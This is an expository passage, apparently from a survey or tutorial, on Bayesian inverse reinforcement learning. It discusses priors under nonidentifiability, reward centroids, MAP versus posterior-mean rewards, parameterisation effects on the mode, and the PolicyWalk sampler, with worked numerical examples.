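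On a 10 × 10 grid, one group of simulated demonstrators liked red objects and avoided blue ones, and the other did the reverse. After 500 rounds, the program had sorted all 20 demonstrations correctly. In runs stopped after 300 rounds, it found three groups for α up to 5 and four for α of 7 or 10. With a third kind of demonstrator, agreement with the true grouping (1 is perfect, 0 is random) fell to 0.58 on one map and 0.48 on another.

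The recovered rewards were inaccurate overall, even though the grouping was correct. Katupilla and Lakshminath describe the weights that mattered as accurately recovered, but with all weight vectors scaled to length 1, the average distance between the true and recovered vectors was 1.355. Two perpendicular vectors of that length, which have zero cosine similarity, are 1.414 apart. The default map contained no blue objects, so the weight on blue had no effect on behaviour, and no number of demonstrations could have updated its prior.

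### Why more demonstrations do not remove the prior

In most statistical problems, the prior eventually stops mattering. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows around the true value, and Bayesian and maximum-likelihood estimates come to agree. This requires different parameter values to predict different data, but in inverse reinforcement learning, different reward functions often predict the same behavior.

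To see what happens instead, split the reward into a part θ that behaviour reveals, such as the differences between Q-values, and a part v that it doesn't, such as the free number for each state in the theorem of Cao and colleagues. The likelihood depends only on θ, so

p(θ, v | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ) p(v | θ)

and therefore p(v | θ, D) = p(v | θ). The demonstrations can determine θ as precisely as one likes. Once θ is known, however, the distribution of v is exactly what the prior made it.

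If a demonstrator chooses the first of two actions 73 times out of 100, the estimated difference in rewards is about 1. If the two rewards have independent Gaussian priors of equal width, their average is independent of their difference. The posterior for the average is then identical to its prior, no matter how many choices we observe. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, notes that a proper prior always yields a posterior in a nonidentified model, but the data are uninformative about some quantities.

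A uniform prior between −1 and 1 behaves a little differently. Before any data, the average of the two rewards can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. If the rewards differ by 1, the average must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, because otherwise one reward would fall outside the prior's bounds. The demonstrations therefore narrow the average's range, but only because of these bounds, and the narrowing stops once the difference is known.

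Econometricians call such models partially identified, because the data determine a set of values rather than a single one. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* proves that when inequalities define this set, the posterior vanishes exponentially fast outside it but stays above a positive constant inside it if the set has an interior. An optimal demonstrator produces such a set, because each chosen action has to be at least as good as the alternatives.

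A narrow posterior over rewards may reflect the prior more than the demonstrations. In the box example, the average is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, so a 90% credible interval leaves out a tenth of the values, even though they fit the data as well as the rest. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) proves that Bayesian highest-density sets exclude parts of the estimated set even in large samples, whereas frequentist confidence sets extend beyond its edges.

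The overall level of the rewards makes no difference to an agent's choices, but other unidentified parts do. Suppose the building with the kitchen on the left and the office on the right has three such hallways. Either a reward of 0.9 for each left door or a single reward of 1 for the kitchen would still explain a demonstrator who always goes left. A uniform prior over a box that contains both reward functions gives them equal density. A Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives the kitchen explanation 2.0 times the density of the door explanation, and a Laplace prior with b = 1 gives it 5.5 times.

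If someone swaps the rooms, these ratios determine which door the robot takes. The Laplace prior favors a single cause, which seems sensible here but is an assumption about what people want.

One response is to test how much the answer depends on the prior. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* considers a neighbourhood of priors around a benchmark prior and picks the estimate or decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that neighbourhood. The analyst still has to choose the neighbourhood's size.

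### Equal weight to rewards is not equal weight to policies

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study a robot that has to act in a new environment, perhaps under new constraints, with nothing to go on but the old demonstrations. The policy loss that matters is the loss in the new environment under the true reward. Since the true reward is unknown, they sort existing methods by what these minimise instead:

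Best case: the smallest loss under any reward in the feasible set

Worst case: the largest loss over the feasible set

Average case: ∫ w(R) × loss(π; R) dR over the feasible set, where w(R) is the weight of each reward

Best-case methods choose one reward from the feasible set and follow it, which works if that reward is right. Lazzati and Metelli place maximum entropy IRL and the most probable reward in this group. Worst-case methods can be too cautious and are hard to compute. They also need a bound on the rewards, because scaling up a reward without limit can make the loss of every policy infinite. Average-case methods lie between these extremes, and Lazzati and Metelli prefer them. In a Bayesian reading, w is the prior.

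The usual prior for someone without information is the uniform one, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that it makes some policies more likely than others. In their example, a demonstrator can stay in state 1 or move to state 2 for good. State 2 offers two actions, and both remain there. All four rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, and the discount factor is close to 1, so the reward for the move itself hardly counts. Staying in state 1, with a preference for the first action in state 2, is optimal when

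R(stay) ≥ R(first action) ≥ R(second action)

This order is one of six equally likely orders, so the policy has a probability of 1/6. The two policies that stay each have a probability of 1/6, and the two that move each have 1/3, because state 2 has two chances of a high reward. A uniform distribution over the four deterministic policies would give each 1/4.

The imbalance can be more extreme if rewards depend only on the state, as they do in Ramachandran and Amir's model. Suppose the demonstrator can stay in either of two states or switch between them. Switching at every step is optimal only when both states have the same reward, which has probability zero.

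The uniform prior also affects softmax demonstrators, giving less weight to those who choose more consistently. With two actions, one state and beta equal to 1, the rewards that fit a demonstrator who chooses evenly form a line through the box. Lazzati and Metelli measure its length as 2. For a demonstrator who prefers one action two to one, the length is 2 − log 2, or about 1.31, because a larger difference between the two rewards leaves less room to shift both up or down.

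### The replacement priors and their average rewards

Lazzati and Metelli replace the bound on rewards with bounds on the state values V(s) and the shortfalls L(s, a), which determine the reward through R(s, a) = V(s) − L(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]. For softmax demonstrators, the new prior is uniform over all rewards for which V(s) lies between −C₁ and C₁ and L(s, a) is at most C₂. A softmax policy determines every L(s, a) but doesn't constrain V(s). The values can therefore vary over the same range for every policy whose shortfalls are at most C₂, so the prior gives all these policies the same weight.

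Optimal demonstrators need a correction. Turning values and shortfalls into rewards stretches volume by a factor |det(I − γP)|, where P contains the transition probabilities under the policy, and this factor differs between policies. Lazzati and Metelli widen or narrow the range of V to cancel it. With n states and k actions, the volume for every deterministic policy is then

(2C₁)ⁿ × C₂^(n(k − 1))

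The next step is to average the rewards in the feasible set, since minimising the average loss amounts to planning with this average reward, or centroid. Samplers usually approximate such averages, but here a formula exists. V(s) is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero, and only −L(s, a) remains. After rescaling, the centroids are:

| Model of the demonstrator | Average reward for action a in state s |
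|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 if the demonstrator takes a in s; 0 for other actions there; 1/k for every action in an unvisited state |
| Maximum causal entropy | log π(a given s) |
| Softmax over optimal Q-values | log [π(a given s) / π(most frequent action given s)] |

The two logarithmic formulas assume that the demonstrator visits every state. If a demonstrator takes three actions in a state 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the softmax centroid assigns those actions rewards of 0, −0.69 and −1.79. The maximum causal entropy centroid assigns −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. In a state where the demonstrator takes one action 90% of the time, the highest maximum causal entropy reward is −0.11, compared with −0.51 in the first state. An agent that plans with this centroid in a new environment therefore gains about 0.4 per step by moving to states where the demonstrator was more decisive, whether or not those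 states were better.

These formulas require no planning or transition model. For an optimal demonstrator, the estimate is exact once the data contain every state on the demonstrator's paths. If there are 100 such states and each trajectory has at least a 10% chance of reaching any given one, 76 trajectories are enough with 95% confidence. For the other two models, the number of trajectories needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε², and it also grows as the demonstrator's rarest action becomes rarer.

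In the original environment, planning with any of the three centroids gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli simulated planning in a new environment, using a 10 × 10 grid with four directional actions and an action for staying put. In the new environment, each directional action moved the agent the opposite way, and some versions also put cells off limits. One demonstrator moved right for a few steps and stopped, and another acted at random with different probabilities. In both cases, the resulting policy tended to repeat the recorded actions in the cells where the demonstrator had used them. It closely resembled a policy designed to match how often the demonstrator took each action in each cell, except that it gave all visited cells equal weight.

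The simulations illustrate what the method does but don't compare its policy loss with that of other methods. Whether replaying the demonstrator's actions is correct depends on what the demonstrator wanted. For example, someone who pressed "right" to reach a cell on the right should now press "left".

Lazzati and Metelli prove that if a softmax demonstrator visited every state and there are no new constraints, planning with the centroid repeats the old optimal actions in every new environment. This happens because the centroid gives the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state a reward of 0 and every other action a negative reward. If the kitchen and office were swapped, the robot would still take the left door and end up in the office. With the Laplace prior, it would have gone to the kitchen if the door and kitchen explanations were the only candidates.

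An earlier paper by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine found that the reward log π can fail in new environments, and added assumptions to get a reward that transfers better. Lazzati and Metelli reply that without such assumptions, their centroid minimises the average loss. This is true for the weights they chose, so their reply depends on whether those weights represent having no information well.

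### Whether equal weight to every policy is neutral

A two-state example from Lazzati and Metelli gives a reason to doubt their claim that the uniform prior over rewards is biased. A policy specifies an action in every state, but if the demonstrator starts in state 1 and stays there, the action specified for state 2 has no effect. An observer can therefore see only three kinds of behaviour: staying, moving and taking the first action, or moving and taking the second. Weighting the four policies equally gives these behaviours probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, while the uniform prior over rewards gives each 1/3.

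Neither division is wrong, but each is neutral only about the things it counts. Someone who believes that the three lasting rewards are independent and similar should expect the demonstrator to move two times out of three. Someone who expects even odds must believe that the rewards in state 1 tend to be higher, or that those in state 2 tend to resemble each other. Lazzati and Metelli also show that the uniform prior treats all deterministic policies equally when averaged over all possible transition probabilities, so the imbalance comes from the layout of a particular environment.

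The replacement priors depend on that layout and on the model of the demonstrator. They would be odd as beliefs, since what a person wants shouldn't depend on the floor plan of the building where they were observed. Lazzati and Metelli accept this and treat their priors as a mathematical tool, not a claim about where rewards come from.

A prior that gives each action the same chance of being optimal in the original environment may also fail to do so in the new one, where the robot has to act. In their counterexample, two actions in state 1 originally both lead back to it, and the prior gives each the same chance of being optimal. In the new environment, the first action still leads back to state 1, but the second leads permanently to state 2. With a discount factor close to 1 and C₂ twice as large as C₁, their formulas imply that staying is optimal with probability 1/3 and leaving with probability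 2/3. Leaving is more likely to be optimal because the prior spreads the reward of the best action in state 1 over the same range as the reward in state 2, and the first action is often not the best one. An ordinary uniform prior over rewards would have given even odds in both environments.

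## The most probable reward

The MAP (maximum a posteriori) reward is the one at the highest point of the posterior. Since p(D) is the same for every reward, finding it means maximising

log p(D | R) + log p(R)

The first term is the log-likelihood, and the second penalises rewards that the prior makes improbable. A Gaussian prior centred on zero subtracts Σ r²/(2σ²), which is called L2 regularisation or weight decay in machine learning. A Laplace prior centred on zero subtracts Σ |r|/b. A uniform prior over a box subtracts the same amount everywhere inside it, so the MAP reward is the maximum-likelihood reward within the box.

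The penalty can determine parts of the reward that the likelihood leaves open. For the demonstrator who takes the first of two actions 73 times out of 100, the likelihood fixes only the difference between the two rewards, which is about 1 when beta is 1. Adding independent Gaussian priors with a standard deviation of 1 gives a single maximum near (0.485, −0.485). The priors set the average of the rewards to 0 and shrink the difference to 0.97. More observations would undo the shrinkage, but the priors would still set the average.

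### Earlier algorithms as posterior modes

Many early IRL papers don't mention a posterior, but their algorithms also maximise a score for how well a reward fits the demonstrations, sometimes with a penalty. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this resemblance to describe five of these algorithms as MAP inference. They replaced the softmax likelihood with exp(β f(D; R)), where f can be any measure of how compatible a reward R is with the demonstrations D.

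The list includes maximum entropy IRL, a method by Ng and Russell, maximum margin planning, policy matching, and MWAL. Maximum margin planning seeks a reward under which the demonstrator's policy outperforms every alternative by a margin. Policy matching fits the observed action frequencies directly. MWAL treats the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses nonnegative feature weights that sum to one.

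| Algorithm | Compatibility score f | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories | Demonstrator's return minus the best possible return, both under R | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its margin term | The same difference, or minus its square | Gaussian |
| MWAL | Smallest advantage, over all features, of R's optimal policy over the demonstrator | Uniform |
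| Policy matching | Minus the squared gaps between predicted and observed action frequencies | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | Log-probability of the demonstrated paths | Uniform |

The table reveals hidden assumptions but doesn't show that they are good. A reward of zero everywhere scores 0 in the first two rows. If the demonstrator is optimal and the estimates of return are accurate, no reward can score higher, and the Gaussian prior then makes zero the most probable reward. Maximum margin planning avoids this useless answer with the margin term that Choi and Kim leave out.

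The word "posterior" is also used loosely here. A likelihood has to sum to one over all the records a demonstrator might produce. For most choices of f, exp(β f) does not, and dividing by its sum would introduce another term that depends on R. The proofs in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2015) omit that term. Only the maximum entropy score is already the logarithm of a proper probability, so the other rows describe penalised fitting more than Bayes' rule.

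Ramachandran and Amir had stated a similar result in 2007 for a different algorithm in Ng and Russell's paper, one that starts from a complete optimal policy. That algorithm maximises the lead of each demonstrated action over the next best one, minus a penalty proportional to Σ |r|. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem equates its answer with the MAP reward under a Laplace prior, but they give no proof. The penalties match, but the scores for fit differ, at least if the softmax likelihood is properly normalised. In a single choice between two rewards, each extra unit of lead adds the same amount to Ng and Russell's score, so their algorithm returns either no difference or the largest difference allowed. Under the softmax, each extra unit adds less than the one before. For one observed choice with beta = 1 and b = 4, the MAP difference is log 3, or about 1.1.

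### Climbing to the mode

Choi and Kim find the MAP reward by gradient ascent. Each step follows the gradient of the log-likelihood plus the gradient of the log-prior. A zero-mean Gaussian prior pulls each reward r towards zero by r/σ². The likelihood depends on optimal Q-values, which have kinks where the gradient is undefined. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues smoothed these kinks, but Choi and Kim show that gradient ascent can use the exact Q-values.

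Suppose γ is 0.9 and arrival is worth 10. A toll road takes two steps and reaches the destination on the third, for a return of 8.1 − 1.9c, where c is the cost of each toll step. A free road arrives on the fifth step and returns 6.56. The value of the best route is the larger of these two returns. As c increases, this value falls with a slope of −1.9 until c reaches 0.81, then stays flat. The slope is undefined only at c = 0.81, where the two roads tie.

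The same holds with many states and rewards. Each policy has an optimality region, the set of rewards under which it is optimal. Inside that region, the optimal Q-values are that policy's Q-values, which are linear in the reward. Their slopes are the discounted number of times each state-action pair occurs under the policy. A policy is optimal when no action has a higher Q-value than the one it chooses. These conditions are linear inequalities in the reward, so the regions have flat boundaries. The boundaries have no volume, so the optimal Q-values are differentiable almost everywhere. If a step lands on a boundary, the slope from either side can replace the gradient, because optimal Q-values are convex in the reward.

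Planning takes the most computation in each step, and the regions make much of it unnecessary. After solving the planning problem for the first reward, the program stores the optimal policy and the matrix H that defines its region. It then takes a gradient step and checks whether H times the new reward has any positive entry. If it has none, the old policy is still optimal, and the program reuses the policy and the slopes of its Q-values. Otherwise it checks the regions it stored earlier and plans again only if none of them contains the new reward. In the toll example, a program that moved c from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.7 would plan once. Choi and Kim report that caching made their method 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

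Gradient ascent may still stop at a local maximum below the global one. The log-likelihood of a choice is βQ(s, a) minus log Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), and both terms are convex in the reward. The difference between two convex functions can have several local maxima, so the result can depend on the starting point even when the prior has removed every flat direction.

In their 2015 paper, Choi and Kim also treat beta as unknown. They put a gamma prior on beta and another prior on the mean and spread of the rewards, then search for the joint mode of beta and the reward. The user doesn't have to guess beta, and in their grid tests with optimal demonstrators, this method gave a lower policy loss than fixing beta at 1. But beta and the scale of the reward can't be separated using the demonstrations alone, so the priors determine how much of the consistency in the demonstrator's choices is explained by strong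 preferences and how much by careful choice.

### What later work does with it

The MAP reward is a single set of numbers, which makes it easy to read. In *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shinde and Doshi (2025) apply Choi and Kim's gradient method to records of real computer intrusions. They turn system logs into sequences of attacker actions, such as gaining root access or deleting evidence, and infer weights on six features, including impact, evasion and time spent in the system. They hope the weights will identify an attacker who has switched tools. Nobody knows the attackers' true preferences, so Shinde and Doshi check whether two IRL methods agree. Agreement is reassuring, but methods that use the same features and the same model of the computer can make the same mistakes.

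Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use MAP estimation when the learner has only a fixed data set and no simulator. They estimate the reward together with the demonstrator's own beliefs about how the environment works. A driver who heads for a bridge may like bridges, or may believe that this one is free of traffic. Wei and colleagues therefore maximise the average over the recorded steps of

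log π(a | s) + λ log P̂(s′ | s, a)

where π is the best policy for the estimated reward and beliefs, with a bonus for unpredictability, and P̂ is the believed probability of the transition that followed. They call the second term a prior, with λ expressing how accurate they think the demonstrator's beliefs are. Since it uses the recorded transitions, it works more like a second likelihood with an adjustable weight.

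A large λ forces the learned model to fit the data where there are data. Elsewhere, the first term pushes the model towards outcomes that are bad for the learner's policy, so the learner plans for the worst case. On a 5 × 5 grid with λ at 0.001, the program gave high rewards to cells far from the goal and predicted illegal diagonal moves. With λ at 0.5 or 10, the high rewards were close to the goal and illegal moves were rarer. On simulated robots, with ten demonstrated trajectories per task, the two versions of the method beat four earlier methods in six of nine settings, though one version was unstable in training.

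These results support estimating reward and beliefs together. They are not evidence that the mode is better than other summaries of the posterior, because Wei and colleagues did not try any others. They do note that the same framework could be used to approximate the full posterior. Bajgar and colleagues approximate the full posterior over rewards and use it to choose the policy.

### The loss that the mode minimises

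Textbooks usually justify MAP estimation with the zero-one loss, which is 0 if the estimate is exactly right and 1 otherwise. With a finite list of candidate rewards, the expected loss of an estimate is one minus its posterior probability, so the most probable reward minimizes the expected loss.

If rewards can vary continuously, each value has probability zero. Every estimate then has an expected loss of 1, so the criterion cannot be used to choose between them. The standard fix is to allow a tolerance ε, so that the loss is 0 when the estimate lies within ε of the true reward. The best estimate is then the centre of the ball of radius ε that contains the most posterior probability. The argument is that this centre moves to the mode as ε shrinks to zero.

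Bassett and Deride (2016), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, prove that the best estimate need not approach the mode as the tolerance shrinks. Their counterexample is a continuous density on the real line with a sharp peak of height 1 at zero and flat-topped bumps starting at 1, 2, 3 and so on. The bump at n is 1 − 1/2ⁿ high and about 1/2ⁿ wide. No bump reaches a height of 1, so the mode is zero. With a tolerance of 1/8, however, the interval around zero contains a probability of 0.17, while an interval on the bump at 2 contains 0.18. With a tolerance of 1/32, the best interval lies on the bump at 4. Along this sequence of shrinking tolerances, the best estimate keeps moving further from zero.

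Bassett and Deride also give a condition that rules this out: for some height, the set of points where the density exceeds that height must be bounded and have an interior. Any single-peaked density, meaning one for which this set is convex at every height, meets the condition. The usual posteriors in IRL also meet it, even when they have several peaks. A uniform prior confines the rewards to a box, and under a Gaussian or Laplace prior the posterior approaches zero as rewards grow large in magnitude, because the softmax likelihood never exceeds 1. The limiting argument is therefore sound for these posteriors.

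The loss itself is harder to defend. It assigns the same penalty to an estimate just outside the tolerance as to one that reverses every preference, and it does not depend on how the robot will use the estimate.

*Revisiting maximum-a-posteriori estimation in log-concave models* offers a different justification, for posteriors whose logarithm is concave. Let φ(R) be −log p(R | D), and let the loss of an estimate u be the height of φ(u) above the tangent to φ at the true reward R:

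loss(u, R) = φ(u) − φ(R) − ∇φ(R) · (u − R)

Mathematicians call this a Bregman divergence.

*Revisiting maximum-a-posteriori estimation in log-concave models* (2016) shows that, when the posterior is log-concave, the MAP estimate minimises the posterior average of the loss φ(u) − φ(R) − ∇φ(R)·(u − R), where φ is the negative log posterior, u is the estimate and R is the true reward. The slope ∇φ(R) averages to zero, so only φ(u) in the average loss depends on u, and φ is lowest at the mode. *Maximum-A-Posteriori Estimates in Linear Inverse Problems with Log-concave Priors* (2014) had reached a similar conclusion for a narrower class of problems. However, this loss is built from the posterior, so it changes whenever new demonstrations arrive, and a designer who cares about lost return has no obvious reason to adopt it. The posterior in IRL is also not always log-concave, because its logarithm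 contains Q-values that are convex in the reward.

### The same belief on another scale

Suppose a robot can cross a lawn or take a detour that reduces its reward by 1.5 because of the lost time. The demonstrator attaches an unknown penalty w to crossing the lawn, so the detour is better only when w exceeds 1.5. The posterior density of w is w exp(−w) for positive w. Its mode is 1, so a robot that plans with the mode crosses the lawn, even though the median (about 1.68) and the mean (2) both exceed 1.5.

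Another programmer might describe the same belief in terms of u = log w. Probabilities of events stay the same, but densities do not, because equal steps in u correspond to larger and larger steps in w. The density of u is the density of w multiplied by dw/du, which is w:

w exp(−w) × w = w² exp(−w)

This is highest at w = 2, so the second robot takes the detour. Both robots have the same information and assign the same probability, 56%, to the detour being worthwhile. Other scales give still other answers:

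| Scale on which the density is written | Value of w at the mode | Route |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 0 | Lawn |
| w | 1 | Lawn |
| log w | 2 | Detour |
| 1/w | 3 | Detour |

The median is 1.68 on all of these scales. The mean changes with the scale, and the average of log w corresponds to a penalty of about 1.53.

*Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) calls the mode's dependence on parameterisation very unnatural, because there is rarely a good reason to prefer one parameterisation. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model can be rewritten so that any chosen parameter setting becomes the mode. Multiplying all rewards by a constant, or taking fixed linear combinations of them, does not cause this problem, because such changes stretch the density equally everywhere. The problem arises with nonlinear changes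 of scale, such as using logarithms to keep weights positive, and with neural networks. Training a reward network with weight decay finds the most probable network parameters, which generally do not give the most probable reward function.

Qiu and colleagues examine the obvious remedy of maximising the density of the function itself. This requires a correction for how strongly the function responds to each parameter. In a regression test, the corrected method found more probable functions and generalised better. But for neural networks, the correction can create worthless solutions with infinite density and require orders of magnitude more computation. The user must also decide which inputs count when comparing two functions.

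Geometric remedies require a similar decision about which standard volume to use. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) defines a mode that is the same in all coordinates by measuring density relative to such a volume. *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds* finds that, for the spread of a Gaussian, this kind of mode is the maximum-likelihood estimate. When the standard volume is the prior itself, the two coincide because dividing the posterior by the prior leaves only the likelihood. The mode then no longer depends on the scale, but the prior has no influence on it either.

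Each reward in a finite list has a probability instead of a density, so changing scale cannot move the mode. The mode still depends on how finely the list divides the possibilities. In the four-route example, R1 has a posterior probability of 0.5 and R2 has 0.3. If the designer had instead listed two slightly different versions of R1, each with a posterior probability of 0.25, R2 would be the most probable reward and the robot would take route B instead of A.

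### Modes in many dimensions

A reward can have the highest posterior density even though most of the probability lies far from it. In a problem with 100 states and a separate reward for each action in each state, even unlimited demonstrations from a softmax demonstrator leave the reward free to vary in 100 directions. If the prior on each reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior in those directions is Gaussian with the same standard deviation. A typical sample then lies at a distance of about 10 from the mode, and only about one in 500 is closer than 8. The density is e⁵⁰ times higher at the mode than at a typical sample, but there are vastly more rewards farther out.

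These differences can change the best policy in a new environment, and the mode then represents a posterior whose samples almost all differ from it. With a Laplace prior, the posterior mode often sets some rewards to exactly zero, as with the bookshop on the walker's detour. A reader may conclude that the demonstrator doesn't care about bookshops, even though the posterior gives that exact value a probability of zero.

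Ramachandran and Amir object to the MAP reward because they expect posteriors in IRL to have several peaks, and the tallest may not represent the rest. Choi and Kim prefer the MAP reward because it usually explains the demonstrations, while an average also includes rewards that conflict with them.

For the delivery robot, the MAP reward is R1, so it takes route A and earns 10 if R1 is correct. There is a 30% chance that R2 is correct, in which case the robot earns 2 where route B would have earned 9. There is also a 20% chance that R3 is correct, in which case route A returns −20. The zero-one loss counts these two mistakes as equally bad, so the robot would still take route A if the −20 were −2,000.

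## The posterior mean reward

The posterior mean reward is the average of all candidate rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Unlike the MAP reward, it depends on the size of possible mistakes. If route A's return under R3 fell from −20 to −2,000, its average return would drop from 1.6 to −394.4.

Ramachandran and Amir use the posterior mean reward for both of their tasks. In reward learning, it minimises the expected squared error. In apprenticeship learning, planning with it gives the policy with the highest expected return, and they conclude that this policy also minimises the expected policy loss. The apprenticeship learning result matters more in practice, but it depends on several conditions.

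### Squared and absolute error

Let R be the unknown reward of one state and r an estimate of it. The expected squared error has two parts:

E[(R − r)²] = Var(R) + (E[R] − r)²

The variance doesn't depend on r, and the other term is zero when r equals the mean. The total squared error over many states is a sum of such expressions, so the best estimate uses the mean in every state.

Minimizing expected absolute error gives the median instead. A small increase in r raises the error if R lies below r and reduces it by the same amount if R lies above. The two effects balance when R is equally likely to be on either side of r.

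Suppose the cost of a toll step is 1 with probability 0.40, 2 with probability 0.35, and 6 with probability 0.25. The mode is 1, the median is 2, and the mean is 2.6. If the largest cost were 60 instead of 6, the mean would be 16.1, but the median would still be 2. Statisticians often prefer the median because a few extreme values can't move it far.

For planning, this stability can be a fault. Suppose a robot knows that a gardener cares about exactly one of three flowerbeds, but not which one. Driving over that bed has a reward of −9, and driving over either of the others has a reward of 0. Each bed has a probability of 2/3 of being unimportant, so its median reward is 0. A robot that plans by adding the medians therefore predicts a reward of 0 for driving over all three, although the reward is certain to be −9. The mean reward for each bed is −3, and because means add up along a path, which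 medians generally don't, the means give the correct total of −9. A robot that plans with the means would take a detour with a reward of −5 instead, which it would reject if it used the medians.

### Sampling with PolicyWalk

The posterior mean is easy to compute for a short list of candidate rewards, but with a separate reward for each of 100 states, it is an integral over 100 dimensions and rarely has a formula. Ramachandran and Amir approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the space of rewards and spends more time where the posterior density is higher. The average of the rewards it visits approaches the posterior mean.

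Their sampler, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid with spacing δ. It starts at a random grid point, computes the optimal policy for that reward, and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a neighbouring grid point at random as the proposed reward.
2. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed reward.
3. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the policy's own choice, update the policy until it is optimal again, starting from the old one.
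4. Move to the proposed reward with probability min(1, proposed density / current density). Otherwise stay put.

Step 4 makes the time the sampler spends at each point proportional to the point's density. If one point has half the density of its neighbour, the sampler accepts half of the proposed moves to it and all of the proposed moves back, so it spends half as much time there. Only the ratio of densities matters, and p(D), the overall probability of the demonstrations, cancels out of that ratio. The sampler therefore never has to compute p(D), which is hard to do.

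Steps 2 and 3 save planning time in much the same way as Choi and Kim's later search for the posterior mode. A small change in the reward often leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and when it doesn't, a few updates to the old policy are usually enough to make it optimal again.

To check the sampler, Ramachandran and Amir generated many rewards for a 16-state problem and kept those that led the demonstrator to produce the same trajectory. They plotted these rewards for two of the states beside PolicyWalk's samples, and the two plots looked very similar. This is encouraging, but they compared the plots only by eye and for only two of the 16 dimensions.

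Ramachandran and Amir also prove that, with a uniform prior on a box, PolicyWalk comes within ε of the posterior in a number of steps at most proportional to N² log(1/ε), where N is the number of states and, in the proof, also the number of observations. The proof requires Rmax, which sets the size of the box, to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They say this is not really a restriction, because multiplying the mean reward by a constant afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy.

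Shrinking the box beforehand changes the posterior, even though rescaling the rewards afterwards leaves the policy unchanged. In the earlier one-step choice, reducing Rmax from 1 to 0.01 lowers the demonstrator's maximum probability of taking the better action from 88% to 50.5%, so under the model even perfectly consistent choices are almost random. Raising beta a hundredfold would restore the original posterior up to scale. But the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with N × beta × Rmax, so it would no longer guarantee a short run, although PolicyWalk may still be fast on such problems.

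### Why the mean reward gives the best average return

Ramachandran and Amir's Theorem 3 concerns a robot that must choose a policy π while uncertain about R. V(s; π, R) is the return of π from starting state s under reward R, and V*(s; R) is the best return available. The proof starts from the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, written for all states at once:

V(π, R) = R + γ T V(π, R)

Here T is the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under π. Moving the last term to the left and inverting the matrix gives

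V(π, R) = (I − γT)⁻¹ R

Each row of the inverse lists the expected discounted number of visits to every state from one starting state. If w(s, π) is the row for s, then

V(s; π, R) = w(s, π) · R

The visits depend on the policy and the environment, but not on the reward. They therefore stay fixed when we average over the posterior:

E[V(s; π, R)] = w(s, π) · E[R]

The right-hand side is the return of π under the mean reward, so the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the highest expected return. This holds for every starting state s because, in a Markov decision process, one policy can be optimal from every state.

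It remains to connect return with policy loss. The expected loss from s is

E[V*(s; R)] − E[V(s; π, R)]

The first term is the average return of a robot that knows the true reward. It is not linear in the reward, but it doesn't depend on the policy π, so minimising the expected loss is the same as maximising the expected return. Adding the losses from all starting states completes the proof for the sum.

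The table applies this to the four routes, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For route D, the expected return is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × (−4) = 5.3.

| Route | Expected return | Expected policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| B | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| C | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| D | 5.3 | 2.8 |

Each row adds up to 8.1, the average for a robot that knew the true reward. Planning for the mean reward gives route D, which is second best under all three rewards and never loses more than 6. A method that first chooses one of the three rewards and then plans for it can never select D, because D is not the best route under any of them. Choi and Kim object to averaging in rewards that fit the demonstrations poorly, but their objection is mainly to the mean as an explanation of the driver.

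The proof requires averaging the rewards themselves. In the lawn example, the posterior mean of the penalty w is 2, but averaging log w and exponentiating the result gives about 1.53. Planning should use 2, because return is linear in w but not in log w. Similarly, averaging the parameters of several reward networks generally doesn't give the mean reward, because a network's output isn't linear in its parameters.

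Lazzati and Metelli prove a version of the theorem for new environments and for limits on a known cost, such as battery use. The proof still holds because the visit counts in the new environment and the set of permitted policies don't depend on the unknown reward. Their closed-form centroids are mean rewards used in these settings.

### Losses from different starting states

Theorem 3 makes a broader claim than its proof supports. Ramachandran and Amir collect the losses from all starting states in a vector and measure its size with a p-norm:

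(Σ loss(s)ᵖ)^(1/p), summing over all starting states s

With p = 1, the norm is the sum of the losses, and as p grows, it approaches the largest loss. They claim that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected norm for every p, but their proof shows only that it minimises the expected loss in each state. That is enough for p = 1, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, but the expectation of a maximum is not generally the maximum of the expectations.

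The claim fails in a small example. Reward X has probability 0.6 and reward Y has probability 0.4. The robot starts in one of two states and takes one action, x or y, which ends the task. The table gives the loss of each action.

| | Loss under X | Loss under Y | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, action x | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| State 1, action y | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| State 2, action x | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
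| State 2, action y | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

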